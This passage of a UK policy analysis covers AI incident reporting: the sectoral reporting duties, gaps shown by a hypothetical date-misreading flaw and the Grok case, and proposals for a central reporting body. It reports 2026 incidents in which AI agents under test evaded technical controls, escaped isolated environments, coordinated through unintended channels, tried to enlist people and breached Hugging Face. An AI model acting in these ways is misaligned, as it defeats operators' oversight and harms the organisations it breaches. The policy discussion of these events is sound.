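The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to companies that manage other organisations' IT and to suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It would also cover data centres above a certain size and companies based abroad that provide the relevant services in the UK, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

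Companies would have to send their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. They would also have to report some incidents that could have had a significant impact but hadn't yet done so.

This would improve the reporting of AI-enabled attacks. If someone used an AI agent to shut down a water company's control systems, the company would have to report the attack quickly, whether or not it knew that AI was involved. But the Bill would do little to improve the reporting of harmful answers from AI that is working normally. If a model running in a large data centre gave patients dangerous advice, the data centre's operator would not have to report it.

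On 3 November 2026, the government also published a factsheet on AI agents in essential services. A factsheet can't create a legal duty to report, and the 2018 regulations don't cover lending or recruitment as essential services.

The Bill has moved slowly. MPs debated it at second reading on 6 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In May, the King's Speech confirmed that it would carry over into the next session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). Its protections were still proposals in mid-October, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would test them against evidence about how AI companies handle incident reporting (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

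### One flaw in three sectors

To see how these channels would work together, suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model, and the new version sometimes reads British dates in the American order. Three companies have built products on the model, and all three products make mistakes on 9 October.

A patient tells a hospital's triage tool that his chest pain began the day before, on 08/10. The tool reads the date as 10 August instead of 8 October and treats the pain as a long-standing complaint. It gives him low priority, and he dies in the waiting room.

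A lender ignores missed payments more than six months old. One borrower missed a payment nine months ago, on 5 January, but the lending tool reads "05/01" as 1 May and rejects her application.

A job applicant left his last post on 1 September, written as 01/09. The recruitment tool reads the date as 9 January, treats him as out of work since then, and ranks him below the applicants who get interviews.

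| Tool | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What the report would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The manufacturer, once it learns that the tool may have contributed to the death | MHRA | Immediately, and within 10 days at most | A fault in one triage product |
| Lending | The lender, but only if the problem is serious enough for the FCA to expect notice | FCA | Immediately for the most serious matters | Poor decisions at one lender |
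| Recruitment | Nobody | Nobody | None | No report |

Even the report to the MHRA isn't certain. The hospital might blame the death on a busy night, and then the manufacturer might never hear about it. The lender would probably need to find a pattern of wrong refusals before it thought of contacting the FCA. The 24-hour deadline that begins in March 2027 would probably make no difference, because the lending service never stopped working.

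The three companies are unlikely to report to the ICO. All of them processed personal data inaccurately, which may well break data protection law, but none suffered a breach of security. Misreading a correct file is not a reportable alteration, though if a tool had overwritten the correct date in someone's file, its user might have had to consider whether that was one.

The job applicant could complain, but he knows only that he didn't get an interview. Organisations have been required to have a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, under the timetable in the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

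The reports would also understate the flaw's scale. If it harmed five patients, 400 borrowers and 3,000 job applicants, the only clear duty to report would concern the five patients. A good investigation by the triage manufacturer might show the MHRA that a general-purpose model was responsible, but the MHRA still wouldn't know about the borrowers or the applicants.

The developer is the company most likely to connect the three problems, since all three customers might complain to it. It would not have to tell a regulator under any of the four main channels. It could correct the model quickly, and the lender and the recruiter might never learn that they had turned people down by mistake. This could happen because of the gap between regulators' remits, which the government acknowledged in 2024.

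### How regulators learned about Grok

Two regulators learned of the Grok case in early 2026 without receiving a formal report. Users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the images were of children, and many appeared publicly on X. By the first days of January, the story was in the news around the world.

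Ofcom learned of the problem from these public reports. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X had properly assessed the risks, removed illegal content quickly and protected children.

The ICO also acted on public reports. It asked X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, for information in January, and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February. It wanted to know whether the companies had used people's personal data lawfully and had built in safeguards against harmful images. Neither regulator could cover the whole incident alone. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

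Both regulators acted fairly quickly once they knew about the images, but they knew because the images were public. The images don't appear to have triggered any of the four main reporting duties, because Grok had not suffered a security breach and was not a medical device or a financial or telecoms service. If the same images had come from a small app whose users kept them private, the people in the photographs might not have known there was anything to complain about.

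## Whether reports should also go to a central body

### The proposal of June 2024

Ofcom and the ICO found out about Grok from the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had warned in June 2024 that the government would learn of many AI failures this way. *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Shaffer Shane for CLTR, argued that some regulators would collect some reports, but probably not reports of the new kinds of harm that advanced models cause. DSIT itself had no up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

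The paper gives a figure of more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, which counts incidents that news outlets recorded in AI systems already in use. It is not a count of UK cases or of reports to any authority. It is also a poor guide to how often AI fails, because journalists rarely hear about wrongly rejected loans and hear even less often about near misses. It does support CLTR's narrower point that failures are common enough for reports of them to be worth collecting.

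CLTR was worried about four kinds of incident. Foundation models might discriminate in many products at once, or agents built on them might pursue the wrong goals across those products. Public bodies might use AI that wrongly stopped someone's benefits or mismarked an exam. People might misuse AI to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons, and the government might need to respond urgently. AI companions, tutors and therapists might manipulate people who trusted them or give them dangerous advice. CLTR cited the case of a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. Some incidents of this last kind could reach an existing regulator, since an AI therapist may count as a medical device, but a companion app usually would not count as one.

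CLTR recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services. DSIT could do this by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. CLTR called this "low-hanging fruit". Ministers can instruct their own departments to report without passing a law or burdening companies. CLTR also wanted DSIT to ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. Its third recommendation was that DSIT build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The pilot would begin with the most urgent gap but could eventually take in reports from every UK regulator.

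Two and a half years later, the government is moving towards parts of this. It plans a response team for incidents involving AI agents, which shares £115 million with a programme on AI biosecurity, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said was probably AI-enabled, ministers also promised to review whether the stricter cyber rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Even if the Bill did cover them, a benefits algorithm that wrongly stopped payments while running normally would go unreported.

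### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Most of CLTR's examples involved AI that the public was already using. In the incidents that revived the argument in summer 2026, AI agents did things their operators had not intended while developers and AISI were testing or improving models. In his statement to Parliament, Narayan described agents that got around technical controls, reached real systems outside their test environments and tried to get people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unintended channel over several days. In another, an agent broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

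Narayan gave reasons for not overreacting. Some testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, others had misconfigured the environment, and some models still treated the real internet as a simulation after reaching it. The government thought that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, which were evidently not enough to protect them.

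*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces public knowledge of such cases to independent research and to disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators and companies that the agents had breached. None of it came from mandatory reports, although California and the EU already required them for some incidents.

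GovAI's main example is a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be.

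In the UK, a developer whose agent broke out of a test would have no general duty to tell anyone. A British company that the agent broke into might have to notify the ICO if personal data was exposed, but it could easily mistake the agent for an ordinary hacker. This is a good reason for GovAI's recommendation to develop more reliable ways to trace actions to the agent responsible. GovAI also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the more serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, because investigators might otherwise have little evidence.

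GovAI's evidence covers only incidents that somebody disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents of their own, which gives some support to voluntary disclosure. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents stayed private, and a company with more to hide would presumably be slower to publish.

### What parliamentary committees have asked for

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Hugging Face on 4 September. She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan described the incidents at length in a statement to Parliament but announced no reporting duty. The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered other parts of her letter on 18 September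 but left the questions on AI safety to Narayan.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a critical gap. It also found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment and that whistleblowers had too little protection. Both weaknesses would limit what a reporting duty could achieve. An official who learned that a model was dangerous might be unable to stop its use, and an employee might be the only person willing to reveal what a company had left out of its report.

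The committee focused on the most capable models. It suggested that the UK might also need to give AI developers a statutory duty to prevent harm, but acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of these models. A UK reporting duty would therefore probably have to apply to any company that offers its models in the UK, wherever it trains them.

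The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned with people harmed by AI in everyday use. In September it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. Its 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

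The new regulator would mainly exist to protect people's rights, but it could also receive incident reports. Cases like that of the job applicant whose dates the recruitment tool misread would clearly be relevant to its work. If only developers of the most capable models had a duty to report, his case might go unreported unless the developer noticed the fault and the duty covered faults of that kind.

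### The government's position

Ministers have not ruled out changing their approach. Business Quarter reported that a government spokesperson said in September that the existing framework might not always be sufficient, and that any new measures would be evidence-based and focused on identified risks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

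By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, sounded less open to a domestic law. On BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December, he rejected calls for mandatory independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) presents his remarks as a defence of the sectoral approach.

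Reynolds's main worry was losing access to the most advanced models. He said a legal step would be counterproductive if it cost Britain that access, according to the fuller quotation in Faisal (2026), *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*. He also argued that no country could solve the problem with its own law, because the leading models come first from the United States and later from China.

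These are stronger arguments against testing than against incident reporting. A mandatory test can delay a product or keep it off the market, whereas a report is due only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had already notified the EU about Hugging Face, and sending a similar report to London would probably have taken little extra work. OpenAI has also backed binding UK requirements for the few organisations that develop the most capable models, as Business Quarter reported in September. Other developers may be less willing, and a vague duty with heavy penalties could still deter some of them.

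The government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under one of its four proposed guardrails, developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". The Prime Minister's Office has not specified who would receive the reports, how serious an incident would have to be or how quickly developers would have to report it. Even if other countries agreed to the compact, the UK would still have to decide where developers should send their reports.

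### Sector expertise and patterns across sectors

Sectoral regulators know their fields and can act on the reports they receive. Unlike a few analysts running a central database, MHRA staff can tell a dangerous triage error from a trivial one and can require the manufacturer to take the product off the market.

Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, said in *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole* that AI-specific reporting rules seem unnecessary where comprehensive ones exist, such as the EU's cyber security directive, NIS2. But Morin was talking about security incidents, and a secure model can still make errors such as misreading dates.

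The case for a central body rests on faults like that one, which no single regulator would have seen in full. But pooling reports would have been of limited help, because nobody had to report the recruitment errors and a central body can only compare the reports it receives. A new duty to report such errors would do more for the 3,000 job applicants in that example than a new database would.

### Double reporting and the single form

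A separate duty to report to a central body would create extra work for companies that already report incidents to regulators. Suppose an AI agent at a payment firm shuts down the firm's service and exposes customers' data. The firm must tell the FCA within four hours and, in most such cases, the ICO within 72 hours. A central duty would add a third report, probably while the same few staff were still trying to restore the service.

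The firm could instead fill in one form, which the central body would forward to every relevant regulator. This would also help a small company that did not know whom to contact. But the regulators need different information. The ICO wants to know about the risk to people's rights, the FCA about harm to consumers and markets, and the MHRA about a patient's health. A form that covered everything would be long, and a short one would require each regulator to ask follow-up questions.

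Forwarding also takes time. If the central body held the form for five hours, the payment firm would miss its four-hour deadline through no fault of its own. Parliament could prevent this by counting the report as made when the central body receives it, but the FCA would still get it late. When a medical device might soon harm another patient, sending the report straight to the MHRA seems safer.

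### Candour and enforcement

People are more willing to admit mistakes to someone who will not punish them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary US hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and others use to report safety problems in confidence. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs that system and removes names before sharing the reports.

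AI developers may also withhold information for fear of legal action. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

Protecting companies that report incidents could make it harder for regulators to enforce the law and for victims to get compensation they may deserve. A lender might avoid a penalty for discrimination just by reporting it, and strict confidentiality might deprive a rejected borrower of the best evidence for her claim. A narrower protection would avoid some of these problems. The regulator could agree not to use the report itself to punish the company, but could still investigate the failure and act on other evidence. Companies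 that concealed a serious incident would face a separate penalty. Some lawyers would probably still advise their clients to say as little as possible.

Reports of near misses are easier to protect, because nobody has been harmed and so there is no compensation claim that protection could defeat. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reporting of certain incidents with voluntary reporting. The UK could apply this by requiring reports of serious harm and letting anyone report a near miss in confidence.

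GovAI would go further and make reports of near misses compulsory. That might produce reports from companies that would never volunteer them, but officials would need a definition of a near miss that they could enforce. A widely used model may make thousands of small errors a day, and almost any of them could have caused harm in the wrong setting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the threshold for reporting and the choice of whether reports go to regulators or other agencies as separate decisions. The UK could therefore ask for near misses without sending them to the bodies that impose fines.

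### A hybrid, and what it would need

The UK could also divide the work between regulators and a central body. Companies would still report to their sectoral regulators by the current deadlines. If AI might have contributed to an incident, the regulator would send a short standard record to the central body, which would look for connections between incidents and warn others. Companies that already report would have no extra form to send, and regulators would keep their powers. CLTR suggested part of this arrangement, a database that would collect regulators' reports.

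A minimum record might contain the following:

| Information | Use to the central body |
|---|---|
| When the fault began and when someone noticed it | Finding faults that began at about the same time |
| Product, supplier and version | Grouping reports from several customers of one supplier |
| Underlying model, developer and version | Connecting different products built on the same model |
| What went wrong, in a category and a short description | Comparing failures in different sectors |
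| Type of harm, number of people affected, or near miss | Deciding what to look at first |
| The regulator's reference number and a contact | Getting more detail without copying patient or customer files |

In the example of the misread dates, the MHRA's record would describe a patient given the wrong priority, and any record from the FCA would describe a rejected loan. Although the two harms look unrelated, an analyst would have good reason to call the developer if both records listed the same new version of a model and mentioned dates. Once the developer had confirmed the fault, the central body could ask it to warn all its customers, including the recruiter.

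The underlying model might be the hardest detail to obtain. A hospital may know the name of its triage tool but not whose model it uses, and the supplier may switch models between updates. A contract or law would have to require suppliers to give this information to their customers or regulators.

Regulators could agree on common fields and add a question about AI to their forms without legislation, although the FCA might have to consult first. Sharing records that identify companies would be harder. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA can disclose about firms, and section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 similarly restricts Ofcom. Both sections have exceptions, but Parliament would probably need to make clear that regulators could routinely send records to a central body. It would also have to limit what that body could do with them, partly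 because a list of unfixed faults would be useful to attackers.

The same law could create the missing reporting duties, above all for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that use AI in recruitment. Without new duties or a well-used voluntary route, the central body would mostly receive information that regulators already have, though better organised.

It is hard to choose which body should receive the reports. AISI has the technical expertise, and developers already work with it. But it relies on their cooperation to test models, and they might be less forthcoming if it also collected mandatory reports about them. In addition, one of the summer's incidents was AISI's own, so it would sometimes be reporting to itself. The DRCF is voluntary and does not include the MHRA. The regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could hold the records and act on them,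 but Parliament would have to create it first.

The Cabinet Office is probably the most practical place to run a pilot, since it already runs AI strategy and is responsible for AISI. A permanent unit would need a statutory basis and enough independence to report publicly on the government's own failures. The department to which CLTR addressed its proposal no longer exists, and a unit with no basis in law could disappear just as easily in the next reorganisation.
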